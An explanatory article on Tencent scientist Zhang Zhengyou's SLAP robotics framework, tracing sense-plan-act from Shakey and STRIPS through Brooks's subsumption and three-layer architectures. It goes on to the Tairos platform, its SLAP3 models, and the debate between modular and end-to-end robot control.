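# Zhang Zhengyou's SLAP framework for robot intelligence

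## The sense-plan-act pipeline and its weaknesses

SLAP (sensing, learning, action and planning) is a framework for robot intelligence from Zhang Zhengyou, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent and director of its robotics laboratory, Robotics X. Zhang made his name in computer vision. In *Camera Calibration* (2016), he recounts that his first project at Microsoft Research was to look for a way to calibrate cameras without the expensive three-dimensional apparatus of earlier techniques. He worked at Microsoft for two decades, according to The Wire China's *Zhang Zhengyou*.

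Zhang's framework revises an older design called sense-plan-act, in which sensing, planning and execution run as separate stages, one after another. Both are attempts at embodied intelligence, which is intelligence in a system that perceives and acts through a body, usually a robot, and learns from the results. Definitions differ in their details. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, describe a purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment, and they accept a simulated environment if it enforces physical constraints. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition by the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He that starts from a physical body.

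### How the pipeline works

Erann Gat, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described the classic design in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). A sensing system turns raw readings into a model of the world. A planner uses that model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system generates the actions in the plan. Information flows only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Executing the plan is much like running a computer program, so any intelligence the system has is in the planner.

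Suppose a robot has to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen to a person in an armchair. The sensing stage converts camera images into a list of facts: the robot is at the armchair, the cup is on the counter, and the gripper is empty. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from these facts to the goal, "the person has the cup". The execution stage then carries out the actions in order.

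STRIPS, a planner from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), performs such a search. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each action by a precondition and two lists, one of the facts the action deletes from the model and one of the facts it adds. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the model. If the proof fails, it looks for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue and makes that action's precondition a new subgoal.

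In the tea example, handing over the cup would achieve the goal, but the robot must first be holding the cup and standing near the person. To hold the cup, the robot must grasp it, which requires being at the counter. The model already meets the conditions for driving to the counter, so the planner applies that action, updates the model and tries the open subgoals again. The resulting plan is to drive to the counter, grasp the cup, drive back and hand it over. (The example in the 1972 paper is a robot fetching a box from the next room, which takes two steps.) The whole search runs through hypothetical states in the model, and the real kitchen plays no part until the plan is complete.

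STRIPS did the planning for Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI worked on from 1966 through 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main parts of the project's reports. Shakey had a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to the large computers that ran its programs. Its model of seven rooms and their boxes began with 170 logical statements, which the team considered very large for the time. An operator typed a task in English, such as blocking a certain door with a certain box. One program translated the sentence into a logical goal, STRIPS found a plan, and a supervising program called PLANEX carried it out.

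### Where the pipeline fails

The tea robot takes time to plan, and someone may move the cup in the meantime. Gat calls this a basic difficulty of sense-plan-act and notes that building the model takes time too. On the early robots, building the model may have caused more of the delay than planning did. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that Shakey and its contemporaries ran "excruciatingly slowly" on the most powerful computers available, and that perception and model-building took much of the processing time while planning took relatively little. A faster planner would not have solved the problem. The robots could still complete their tasks because hardly anything around them moved. In Shakey's case, the experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, usually once in a run of many hours.

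A step in the plan can also fail. If the gripper closes beside the cup, a robot that only follows its list of steps will still drive back to the armchair and offer the person an empty hand. Gat calls the general pattern "running researcher syndrome", after the researchers who had to chase a robot and press its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn. The remedy is closed-loop control, in which the system senses the results of an action and uses them to correct the next one.

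Shakey did have loops of this sort, so it is a little unfair to treat it as the pure pipeline. Its routines for driving and pushing corrected their own errors, and PLANEX checked before each step which part of the plan still applied. Nilsson's volume describes a planned experiment, with expected results, in which the team would place an unknown box in Shakey's way. A vision routine would measure the box and add it to the model, and PLANEX would then reach the same goal through a different room, using another version of the same plan. These expected results are better evidence of Shakey's design than of its reliability. Shakey also made its corrections between steps or at set checks, which is far too seldom for someone carrying a full cup.

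Sensing errors are harder to catch, because the planner treats the model as correct. If the camera places a cup three centimetres too far left, the planner produces a logically valid plan that makes the robot miss the cup. The SRI team did allow for error in one quantity, the robot's own position. The software raised its estimate of that error after every movement, and when the estimate passed a tolerance, Shakey photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb and recalculated its position. To limit other errors, the team relied on prepared rooms with even lighting, light walls with a dark strip along the floor, and boxes with plain painted surfaces that the camera could tell apart. Brooks argues that Shakey worked only because of this preparation, and he wrote in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched all of its performance in an ordinary office. The Stanford Cart, another robot of that period,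 lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

The Shakey record contains little about contact forces. How hard to grip a cup, how the handle slips and how the tea sloshes on a turn all depend on friction and force, which STRIPS-style facts such as "the robot holds the cup" leave out. In its founding report for the project, SRI declared limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant to the project's purpose, and Shakey moved boxes by pushing them along the floor. One could try to add physics to the model. Roy and colleagues, writing about what a learning robot should have built in, think physical laws would be an extremely useful guide, but they warn that a realistic model of physics may take a lot of computation and is likely to be incomplete.

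The remaining complaint, that the classic pipeline learns nothing from execution, needs qualifying. STRIPS could take a finished plan, replace the particular rooms and boxes with variables, and store the result as a single large action for later use. Fikes and colleagues call this a powerful form of learning, and it did shorten later planning. But STRIPS derived these actions from the planner's own proofs, before the robot had moved. Execution added facts, such as the location of a new box. The driving and pushing routines stayed as the programmers had written them, so a tea robot built that way would keep spilling at the same corner.

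### Brooks's objection

Brooks had criticized the design itself five years earlier. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks 1986), he describes the usual robot as a chain of modules for sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. Engineers must build every module before the robot can do anything, and if they change one module's interfaces, they must also change the neighbouring modules.

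Brooks proposed dividing the work by behaviour. The lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching objects. The next makes it wander, the one above that steers it towards distant places that look reachable, and further layers handle mapping, detecting changes and reasoning about objects. Each layer, together with those below it, forms a complete controller from sensors to motors. An upper layer can read data from the layer beneath and replace some of its signals, which Brooks called subsumption. If the upper layer is too slow, the lower one keeps controlling the robot. A tea-serving robot built this way would still stop for a cat while a higher layer was working out the way to the kitchen.

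In Brooks's 1986 scheme, the sixth level above basic avoidance still forms and executes plans. By 1991 he had gone further, writing that complete internal models of the world, "besides being impossible to obtain, are not at all necessary" for competent action. He argues partly from biology and partly from the history described above, in which rooms built to suit the model made it look feasible.

Subsumption robots moved quickly while their rivals were still computing, but Gat, who had designed a competing architecture, judged that they had reached a limit in what they could do. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, was meant to find and fetch soda cans in an office, and Gat knew of no record of it completing a retrieval without a flaw. He also cites two other roboticists, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the method and reported in 1991 that upper layers interfered with the internal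 workings of lower ones, so that even a small change could force a redesign of the whole controller. Brooks had found a similar fault in the chain of modules. The lack of memory also caused problems. Sonar sometimes misses a smooth wall because the sound bounces away at an angle, and a robot that keeps no record of the wall can drive into it.

### Three-layer architectures

Several groups then kept the planner but no longer used it to control movement directly. Gat traces the earliest description of this approach to James Firby's 1989 Yale thesis, *Adaptive Execution in Dynamic Domains*. Around 1991, Jonathan Connell, Peter Bonasso and Gat developed much the same structure more or less independently. The original papers include Connell's *SSS*, Bonasso's *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control* and Gat's doctoral thesis. In these layered, or hierarchical,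 architectures, slower upper levels set goals and faster lower levels control movement.

Gat sorts the layers by what they store in memory. The bottom layer, the controller, ties sensors to motors in fast feedback loops and keeps almost no memory. Its routines need not always succeed, but they must detect their own failures so that another layer can respond. The middle layer, the sequencer, stores a record of what has happened so far and selects the routine to run now, without searching. The top layer, the deliberator, handles slow, predictive work such as planning, and the robot may switch routines several times before the deliberator produces a result. In the tea case, the controller would keep the cup level, the sequencer would respond to an empty gripper by starting another try, and the deliberator would plan the route.

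Gat tested the idea on a similar errand. In the "deliver the coffee" event at a 1993 robot contest, each robot had an accurate map of a maze but didn't know where in it it was starting. Gat's robot, Alfred, followed a wall and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place on the map. It then searched the possible locations of the coffeepot and drove to the delivery point. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, using contest code that one person had written in three days. The planning was a simple exhaustive search, and Gat argues that good lower layers make such crude planning sufficient. However, this was a single contest in a maze whose walls suited the method. Alfred could not detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when one was near, and Gat's account involves no grasping.

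The designs differed in which layer had control. In 3T, the system from Bonasso's group, the planner passes plans down to the sequencer. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer has control and queries the planner when needed. Brooks doubted all of these designs. He thought that adding a reactive layer improved performance a little and pushed the limits of the reasoning system slightly further off. Gat conceded that the architecture largely ignores sensor processing, world modelling and learning (the L in SLAP).

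### The current vocabulary

Many of the terms in today's debate come from machine learning. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. Given an image of a kitchen, for example, it can list the steps for fetching tea. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor input and instructions directly to actions, with no separate planner. Shakey's "world model" was a set of statements about the current state of its surroundings, but the term now usually means a model that predicts how a scene will change, including after the robot's own actions.

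Sense-plan-act is still the usual point of comparison. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (ACE-Brain Team, 2026) describes the classical pipeline as interpretable and reliable, but fragmented and poor at handling open-ended environments. It describes end-to-end models as good at producing actions but weaker at spatial reasoning, long plans and checking their own progress. The team was presenting its own unified model, so it had a reason to criticize both approaches. The paper's survey also lists "fast-slow" designs among the learned systems, so a learned system can still have layers.

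Chinese policy documents use anatomical terms for this division. Hannas and colleagues quote November 2023 guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that calls for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models. Beijing's February 2025 action plan calls for a large model as the "brain" and, separately, a better "cerebellum" skill model, named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. Roughly, the brain understands the scene and plans the task, and the cerebellum supplies the motor skills. These terms suggest a layered robot, but they don't specify whether the two parts have to be separate networks.

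## The four parts of SLAP and how they are layered

SLAP keeps the three stages of the classic sense-plan-act pipeline and adds learning as a fourth part. In the classic pipeline, a sensor reading affects the motors only through the planner, whereas SLAP puts all four parts in a closed loop.

### The public record

The earliest known public use of the name is from July 2025, when Tencent launched its Tairos platform and called the platform's models SLAP3. Zhang may well have used the name in earlier talks, but no dated example is known. One possible venue is the first China Embodied AI Conference, held in Shanghai on 30 March 2024. Hannas and colleagues list the titles of its fourteen panels, which covered subjects such as embodied touch and the coordination of sensing with control. They don't list the speakers, so it is unclear whether Zhang took part.

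The search is harder because unrelated robotics methods share the acronym. In *SLAP* (2025), it stands for Shortcut Learning for Abstract Planning, and an older method for language-guided manipulation also uses it.

The clearest list of the four parts comes from Tencent's cloud business. China Daily Online's *腾讯云姚一兆:用全栈AI助力具身智能赛道加速发展* (2025) covers a forum in Shenzhen on 20 November 2025, where Tencent Cloud vice president Yao Yizhao spoke. According to the article, Tencent is developing closed-loop interaction among perception, learning, action and planning. These are the parts of SLAP in the order of its letters, but the article mentions neither the acronym nor Zhang, and it is a repost labelled as advertising. It is reasonable evidence of how Tencent presents its technical direction, but a poor source for Zhang's original wording.

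At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, Zhang called the most capable AI of the day a "brain in a vat", good at reasoning and text but without a loop of direct interaction with the physical world. He said Tencent was moving from separate modules to a whole closed loop of "perception, body, action", as Yangcheng Evening News reported in *2026WAIC丨让具身智能听懂人，腾讯一次发布三大具身基座模型* (2026). That loop has no separate place for learning or planning, so it only partly matches SLAP.

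### What each part does

Zhang's 2026 remarks do not define the four parts individually. Each part's function is fairly clear from its name and from what he thinks robots need, but exactly how the parts connect is a matter of interpretation.

Sensing covers sight, touch and force. Zhang wants the three closely combined, and he considers it very important to bring signals that arrive at different rates together with a large model, as Zheng Xutong reported in *对话腾讯张正友* (2026). For the tea robot, a camera finds the cup, force sensors register its weight, and touch sensors in the fingers detect when it starts to slip. Planning needs a description of the scene that includes which object is the cup, where it is, and whether the robot is holding it. Action needs much less information, but needs it sooner. Stopping a slip requires detecting that the cup is moving against the fingers, regardless of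 whether it holds tea or coffee.

Action turns a goal and the latest sensor readings into motor commands. Each movement changes the next readings, which closes the loop between sensing and action. Zhang regards handling objects and touching people as the hardest problems in robotics. He told Zheng Xutong that most current uses are in factories, where a grip that is somewhat too strong or too weak is acceptable for many objects, though not for some, such as glass. A full teacup is also difficult to handle.

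Planning divides a task into subtasks and predicts their results. Zhang considers the lack of prediction a weakness of vision-language-action models and sees world models as a remedy, according to Wei Yingzi (2026), in *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步*. A planner that can predict results could reject a route that takes a full cup over a door sill. It would pass a subtask down to action, which would report back whether the subtask succeeded.

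Learning is harder to place in the sequence because it changes how the other three parts work. Tencent's demonstration robot Xiaoliu ("Little Six") is an example of learning applied to action. According to Yangcheng Evening News, Tencent recorded a massage technique with a system that combines force, touch and vision, then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to reproduce the path and pressure of the hands. The same approach could teach a robot how hard to hold a cup. Learning could also improve sensing, by training the robot to recognize a transparent cup, or planning, by training it to expect spills on a certain route.

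Zhang wants to combine four complementary kinds of training data: web video, first-person video of people handling things, recordings from gloves with sensors, and teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Web video shows many people lifting many cups, but it doesn't measure how hard they squeeze. A sensor glove can measure that for a human hand, while teleoperation records the movements of the robot's own body. Wei reports that Zhang expects pretraining on such data to let robots adapt quickly in structured factory settings with few types of object, perhaps with some extra data from the site.

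A robot can correct an action without learning from it. A hand that tightens when a cup slips is using feedback, but it has learned only if it starts with a better grip on the next cup. Most of what Zhang said about learning in July 2026 concerns training data. Tencent also plans to develop Xiaoliu further in real settings such as nursing homes, which would let the results of its actions shape later versions. Engineers could do that by retraining the robot at intervals, so the plan does not imply that it learns while it works.

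In SLAP, a direct link from sensing to action bypasses planning. The best evidence for this link in Tencent's work is China Daily Online's list of Tairos models, which includes a joint perception-action model alongside separate models for perception and planning. *Cognitive Robotics* (Matteucci, 2018), a set of lecture slides on reactive robots, illustrates the general idea with a housefly, which probably lands on the ceiling without first working out the physics. In SLAP, the planner would still choose the goal, such as where to land.

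### The levels and their speeds

According to Wei, Zhang told reporters at WAIC that he expects layered architecture to remain stable for a long time, "because this is close to the structure of the human brain". He expects the models inside each layer to keep changing. The analogy makes layers plausible, but it doesn't determine how many a robot needs or where to divide them.

The most specific division of work comes from the models that Tencent released at the same event. Yangcheng Evening News compares a vision-language model, which understands images, space and scenes, to the right half of the brain. A second model, RxBrain, acts as the "brain" itself and handles cognition, planning and imagining future states. A vision-language-action model links the "cerebellum" to the body and turns high-level goals into continuous movements that the robot can correct. The first two models share the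 upper level, and the third belongs to the lower one. This describes Tencent's products in 2026, and applying it to SLAP is an inference.

Tencent also uses the word "tier" for something else. Its "three-tier architecture" organizes a cloud service for robot makers into computing infrastructure, model services, and perception and interaction (Tencent, 2026). A robot could use all three tiers with or without a layered controller.

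Zhang told Zheng Xutong that touch feedback takes about 1 millisecond and visual feedback perhaps 30. He is not known to have given a speed for each level of SLAP, but the difference between touch and vision may be one reason a single control loop would not suit everything. If each sense supplied one reading per interval, a controller that waited for each new image would ignore about 30 touch readings.

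### The tea task, level by level

Suppose again that the person in the armchair asks for tea. The planning level produces the same four steps as the classic planner and sends the first, driving to the counter, to the lower level. Once the robot is there, the next instruction might be to take the cup by its handle, perhaps with an image of the expected result.

As the hand approaches, the camera shows that the cup is three centimetres to the right of its expected position. The pure pipeline would miss, but here the lower level steers the hand towards the cup as each new image arrives. The plan stays the same because "grasp the cup" is still the right subtask.

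Touch takes over much of the work when the fingers close. A cup of tea with a mass of 300 grams weighs about 2.9 newtons. If two fingers press on it from opposite sides, friction has to carry that weight, which requires

2μN ≥ mg,

where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If some tea runs down the outside and lowers μ to 0.3, the minimum rises to 4.9 newtons, and a grip that was adequate a moment earlier lets the cup slide. The planner's description, "the robot holds the cup", is the same in both cases.

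The time available is short. An object falling freely from rest covers a distance of ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and t is the time. The table applies this formula to Zhang's two feedback times and an assumed half-second planning step. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Zhang.

| Delay | What it stands for | Distance the cup falls |
|---|---|---|
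| 1 ms | Touch feedback (Zhang's figure) | 0.005 mm |
| 30 ms | Visual feedback (Zhang's figure) | 4.4 mm |
| 500 ms | One planning step (assumed) | 1.2 m |

After 1 millisecond the cup has barely moved, and tightening the fingers can still save it. After 30 milliseconds it has dropped less than half a centimeter, so a quick hand may still catch it. After half a second it has fallen further than the height of a kitchen counter. Real slips are usually slower because the fingers still carry some of the weight. If friction supports half of it, each distance in the table halves, but the planner is still far too late. The motors also need time to tighten the grip after the feedback arrives, so a robot would need longer than 1 millisecond to stop the slip.

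The same calculation is also a reason to keep the grip loop on the robot itself. China Daily Online reports that Tencent's audio and real-time communication services keep delays below 100 milliseconds in interactions with robots made by Dobot. That is quick for a conversation, but a falling cup drops 4.9 centimetres in 100 milliseconds.

The fast loops cannot solve every problem. If someone has moved the cup to another room, the lower level has to report failure so that the planner can arrange a search. Handing over the cup also needs both levels. The planner decides whom to give it to, while force sensors detect when the person has taken its weight and the fingers can open. Zhang accepts imperfect robots in some industrial settings, but he told Zheng Xutong that physical contact with people allows no errors and that robots in homes must be 100% safe.

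### Comparison with sense-plan-act and earlier layered robots

The table below compares the two designs and notes earlier robots that had SLAP's features. The SLAP column follows the interpretation above.

| Point of comparison | Sense-plan-act | SLAP | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from sensors to motors | Through the world model and the planner | Also directly, through a fast loop | Brooks's layers, Gat's controller |
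| Job of the planner | List every action before the robot moves | Set subtasks and predict results while lower levels control movement | Three-layer architectures |
| Response to an error | None during execution in the pure form | Correct the movement, and replan if that fails | Three-layer architectures |
| Learning | No required place in the pipeline | A named part that can change the other three | Conditioned reflexes in a Brooks-style robot |

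The last example is a 2001 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *移动机器人条件反射能力的实现*, in which Gu, Chen and Xi pointed out that the relations between behaviours in Brooks's architecture are fixed. They compared them to unconditioned reflexes, the responses an animal has without training, and concluded that such a robot cannot adapt. They therefore added conditioned reflexes, which an animal acquires when one signal regularly accompanies another. For example, a robot that always backs away after a bump could learn to back away from the sonar echo that precedes it. They reported that the method fitted closely with Brooks's layers and that their experiments showed it was feasible. Robots thus combined fast loops, layers and some learning more than two decades before Tairos.

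SLAP's claim to novelty is therefore narrower. SLAP includes learning, which Gat's architecture largely left out, alongside its other parts, and Tencent now fills its layers with large trained models. But the whole field has moved in that direction. *ACE-Brain-0.5*, from a different team, describes a similar loop in which a robot understands, plans, acts, monitors its progress and improves from experience. SLAP would be more distinctive if it had a rule for which level should learn from which error. When a cup slips, for instance, the fault may lie in the grip, the estimate of the cup's weight or the decision to carry it so full. No such rule from Zhang is known, and without one SLAP looks more like a useful arrangement of existing ideas than a new method of control.

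### Reception before July 2025

Comments from Chinese researchers that mention SLAP by name are hard to find before July 2025. Hannas and colleagues quote leading Chinese scientists on embodied intelligence, but none of the quotes refers to SLAP. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Hannas and colleagues were writing about China's route to general AI and had little reason to discuss one laboratory's control framework.

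Interest in the same components was widespread. In March 2025, the second China Embodied AI Conference issued a white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its fifteen key areas, as Hannas and colleagues list them, include multimodal perception, autonomous learning, object handling, navigation with path planning, and reinforcement learning with adaptive control. All four parts of SLAP have a counterpart in that list, but as separate research fields, with no scheme for connecting them in one robot.

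## Tencent's Tairos platform and the SLAP3 models, 2025

Tencent launched Tairos, the platform that brought the SLAP name into public use, on 27 July 2025 at its forum during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The platform's Chinese name, 钛螺丝, means "titanium screw". According to Li Wenyao's *2025WAIC丨腾讯AI应用全景图亮相,混元3D世界模型首发即开源* (2025), Tencent presented Tairos as the first Chinese software platform to offer robot makers large models, development tools and data services as plug-and-play modules. KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases* (2025) treats "first of its kind" as a marketing claim.

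Robotics X launched Tairos jointly with Futian Laboratory, a provincial laboratory in Shenzhen that works on embodied intelligence for the places where people live. According to ifeng Tech's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026), Tencent built the laboratory with a research institute called IDEA, it opened in November 2024, and Zhang is its director. The laboratory's involvement is therefore not an outside endorsement of Tairos.

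### Why Tencent sells software

Robotics X began by building whole robots. KrASIA's *JD and Tencent want to power robots, not build them* lists a balancing bike from 2018, a four-legged robot with wheels from 2021, a robot hand from 2023 and an elder-care robot from 2024. Zhang explained the change in strategy to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet (Zheng, *Humanoid Robot Sector Awaits Its 'iPhone Moment,' Tencent Executive Says*). When he set up the laboratory in 2018, almost nobody could manufacture a humanoid robot, so his team had to develop both hardware and software. From the second half of 2023, many companies offered robot dogs, humanoids, touch sensors and dexterous hands. Tencent could now supply the "brain" and leave the bodies to others, and Zhang thought its technology would stay in the laboratory without these hardware partners.

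Zhang did not expect quick profits. He told Yicai that humanoid robots had not even reached the stage of the first brick-sized mobile phones, which people at least used despite the price. Most humanoids were still in data collection and development.

Tairos has two parts, models and cloud services. According to China Daily Online, the cloud services include a simulation platform, a data platform and development tools, and customers connect to them through standard interfaces and a software development kit. Tencent also set up an online "data cloud mall" with the company PaXini, where robot developers can get training data. None of the three kinds of model in Tairos is specifically for learning, so much of the L in SLAP may belong to these data and simulation services. This is an inference from the product list, and Tencent may divide the work differently.

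### The three kinds of model

The model part of Tairos is called SLAP3. KrASIA, citing Zhang, describes it as a framework with three classes of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The "3" may refer to these three classes, but no known Tencent statement explains it.

The purpose of each class in the table comes from KrASIA and China Daily Online or from the class's name. The inputs and outputs are inferences that use the tea-serving robot as an example.

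| Model class | Purpose | Probable input | Probable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Break a complex task into steps | A request and a description of the scene | "Drive to the counter", then "grasp the cup" |
| Multimodal perception | Interpret several kinds of sensor data | Camera images and other readings | The positions of the cup, the person and any obstacles |
| Joint perception and action | Connect sensing with movement | The current step and fresh sensor readings | Movements of the arm and hand |

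This arrangement uses perception twice. The perception model would find the cup for the planner, and the joint model would track the cup to guide the hand. The joint model could correct a small error in the cup's position, but if the perception model identifies the sugar bowl as the cup, even a good joint model may pick up the sugar bowl. Catching this error requires a check at the planning level, such as whether the object in the hand contains tea.

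Li's launch report and China Daily Online's description give no model sizes, training data or success rates for the three classes. They also leave unclear whether Tencent trained the joint model on touch and force as well as images, and whether it trained the three models together, both of which matter for a task like carrying a full cup.

### Left brain and right brain

An English translation of an article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr calls the planning models the right brain and the perception models the left. Li's Chinese report doesn't make this division, and in it Zhang compares the whole platform to a "brain" for the robot. Tencent's 2026 material assigns images, space and scenes to the right brain, the reverse of the translation. Wei also describes Tencent's 2026 RxBrain model as a bridge between the two halves that carries language and visual information together. This fits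 the popular idea of a verbal left brain and a visual right brain.

The translation may have swapped the labels, or Tencent may have changed them between 2025 and 2026. Neither explanation is certain without Zhang's original Chinese wording from the 36Kr interview. The labels don't affect how the models work, and "planning" and "perception" are clearer names.

### Early uses

Zheng reported in July 2025 that robots from Dobot, Leju, EngineAI and Unitree were already using Tairos. Customers can take only some of its modules, as an agreement with Unitree shows. In January 2026, Robotics X agreed to supply planning models and multimodal perception models through SDKs and the cloud, and Unitree and its partners would integrate them into Unitree's main robots, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Technology and Tencent Robotics X Lab Form a Strategic Partnership*. The announcement does not include the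 joint perception-action model.

The planned sites were tourist attractions, shopping malls and company showrooms. Tencent's *TAIROS Open Platform for Embodied Intelligence* lists a Unitree G1 guide robot in pilot operation at the Mogao Grottoes exhibition centre in Dunhuang and a retail assistant in an EngineAI shop in Shenzhen. These jobs exercise planning and perception, since a guide has to understand questions, recognize its surroundings and choose what to do next, but they are weak evidence about delicate grasping. They are also weak evidence about SLAP3 in particular, because the page now offers Tencent's newer Hy-Embodied models and does not mention SLAP3.

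### Modules or a single network

Under Zhang's commercial offer, a robot maker can take just the models it lacks. 36Kr reported that end-to-end vision-language-action models had become the mainstream approach, and that some developers might therefore resist using modules. A company with an end-to-end model may have no obvious place to add a separate perception model. Zhang replied that a company able to build its own end-to-end model is not a potential partner.

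This answer defines Tencent's market but doesn't establish which design controls a robot better. It also divides customers too neatly. Leju, one of the first Tairos users, has also developed *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, a vision-language-action model for its Kuavo humanoid. The model takes images, the state of the arms and an instruction such as "pick the red block", and outputs a batch of 50 movement steps. On a benchmark of 25 tasks, it succeeded 48.3% of the time, against 16.3% for the best of three rival models. Leju still appears in Yangcheng Evening News's list of companies that worked with Robotics X in the year to July 2026. It could plausibly want a Tencent planner above its own action model, which would make even a firm with an end-to-end model a potential partner.

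A month after the Tairos launch, *EmbodiedOneVision* took the opposite approach to SLAP3 with EO-1, a single network of 3 billion parameters that handles perception, planning, reasoning and action. EO-1 produces text piece by piece, as a chatbot does, and produces movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a usable sequence. An end-to-end model can therefore still plan, but its planning and movement share the same trained network, so training on one can change the other.

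#### How errors spread

The usual complaint about modules is that each one inherits the mistakes of the one before. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the planning, perception and action modules each have a 95% chance of being right. If any mistake ruins the task and the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

A single network that was right 95% of the time at each step would succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of attempts. That comparison flatters the single network, though, because it has to do all three jobs. If its chance per step were 0.95³, or about 86%, it would do no better than the modules. (The percentages are illustrative and do not describe SLAP3 or any other model.)

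Joint training can have a benefit that the calculation doesn't include. If perception tends to place cups slightly too far left, a network that learns perception and action together can learn to compensate, while a separately trained action module would have to get that correction some other way. SLAP3 seems to allow for this at the lower level, where one model covers both perception and action, but it still separates planning from movement.

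Errors build up over time in both designs. In *P3*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize robot agents that learn about changes in their surroundings and the status of a task only through feedback from separate tools, because this makes errors accumulate. Deng Liming, a robotics specialist at the phone maker vivo, describes a similar problem in the American end-to-end model π0.5. In China.com's *腾讯云TVP走进vivo，共启端侧到具身的万物智能* (2026), a promotional report of an event that Tencent Cloud co-hosted, he says the model adapted better to unfamiliar homes but still accumulated errors in long tasks. Its successor learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, and failed less often.

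Detecting failures may therefore matter more than the number of networks. If the robot in the example noticed every failed step and could retry it once with the same 95% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and all ten would succeed in about 98% of attempts. Some failures, such as spilling a cup of tea, can't be fixed by retrying the step.

#### How much data each design needs

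Modules can learn from different kinds of data. A planner can learn from text and images without any record of motor movements, and a perception model can learn to recognize cups from photographs. An end-to-end model needs examples that connect what the robot sees to what it does, and these are expensive to collect. According to Wei, Zhang told reporters in 2026 that vision-language-action models need large amounts of data to generalize.

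The amount of training data varies widely. Leju's team started from an existing model with 6 billion parameters, retrained it on 680 hours of data covering 100 tasks, and then trained a separate version for each task. The retraining data averaged under seven hours per task, not counting what the original model had already learned. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements for pretraining. Its results kept improving with more data and larger models, and it reached 57.6% on a set of simulated household tasks, where the previous best was 46.6%.

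Leju's example weakens the data argument for modules, because a company can adapt someone else's end-to-end model without paying for all of its training. But the approach has limits, since Leju's robot failed slightly more often than it succeeded, even with a separate version of the model for each task.

Deng doubts that more recordings alone will solve the problem. Deng argues that recordings of the same kind do little to widen what a robot can do, and that imitation teaches a model to resemble the demonstration, whereas the user cares whether the task succeeded. This objection would also apply to SLAP3's joint perception-action model if Tencent trained it mainly by imitation.

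#### Inspecting and replacing parts

If a modular tea robot misses the cup, an engineer can compare the perception model's estimate of the cup's position with the real position and see which part was at fault. In an end-to-end model, that estimate may exist only as a pattern spread over many internal values. A developer can test the whole network and add training examples, but examples that make the robot better with cups may make it worse with plates.

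The main commercial attraction of Tairos is that a company could, in principle, install a better planner and keep its arm controller. Tencent's standard interfaces address the knock-on changes that Brooks complained of, but a fixed interface also limits what one module can pass to the next. If the interface has a field for a cup's position but none for a wet handle, the action model must detect the wet handle itself.

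A vision-language-action model can be a replaceable part of a layered system. *τ₀-VLA Checkpoint* releases the lower level of one such system as a starting point for training on particular robots and tasks. The complete system adds models that propose and review actions, a world model, and a model that scores the options. Buyers of such a system would not have to choose between modules and a vision-language-action model, although the 36Kr dispute implies that they must.

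### Where SLAP3 fits among the main routes

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, distinguish three technical routes in their survey *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望*. The table condenses their comparison.

| Point of comparison | End-to-end | Layered | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | One model maps sensor input to actions | Upper levels plan, lower levels control movement | Predict future states and choose actions accordingly |
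| Response | Fairly fast, with no transfer between levels | Limited by delays between modules | Needs time to predict |
| Data | Large amounts of real interaction | Less, because parts train separately | Simulation and video |
| Inspection | Weak | Possible part by part | Possible by checking predictions |
| Commercial stage | Long-term direction | First choice for current products | Research and exploration |

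SLAP3 belongs mostly to the layered route because it separates planning from movement. Its joint model uses elements of the end-to-end route at the lower level. None of its three classes is called a world model, although a planning model might make some predictions.

In their survey, Xu and colleagues see the market differently from 36Kr. They regard layered systems as the preferred architecture for commercial products, and they think only a few leading companies can afford the data and computing power for the end-to-end route. This supports Zhang's assumption that many robot makers would need outside help. Both accounts may be right, since 36Kr wrote in 2025 about the direction of model development, while the survey appeared a year later and covers what companies can sell.

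The survey's entry on speed also needs qualifying, because an end-to-end model avoids transfers between levels, but a large network takes time to produce each action. Xu and colleagues' own example of a layered system is Helix 02, from the American company Figure AI. It has a slow level for understanding and planning, a second that sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Layering is compatible with learning, since the fastest level was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

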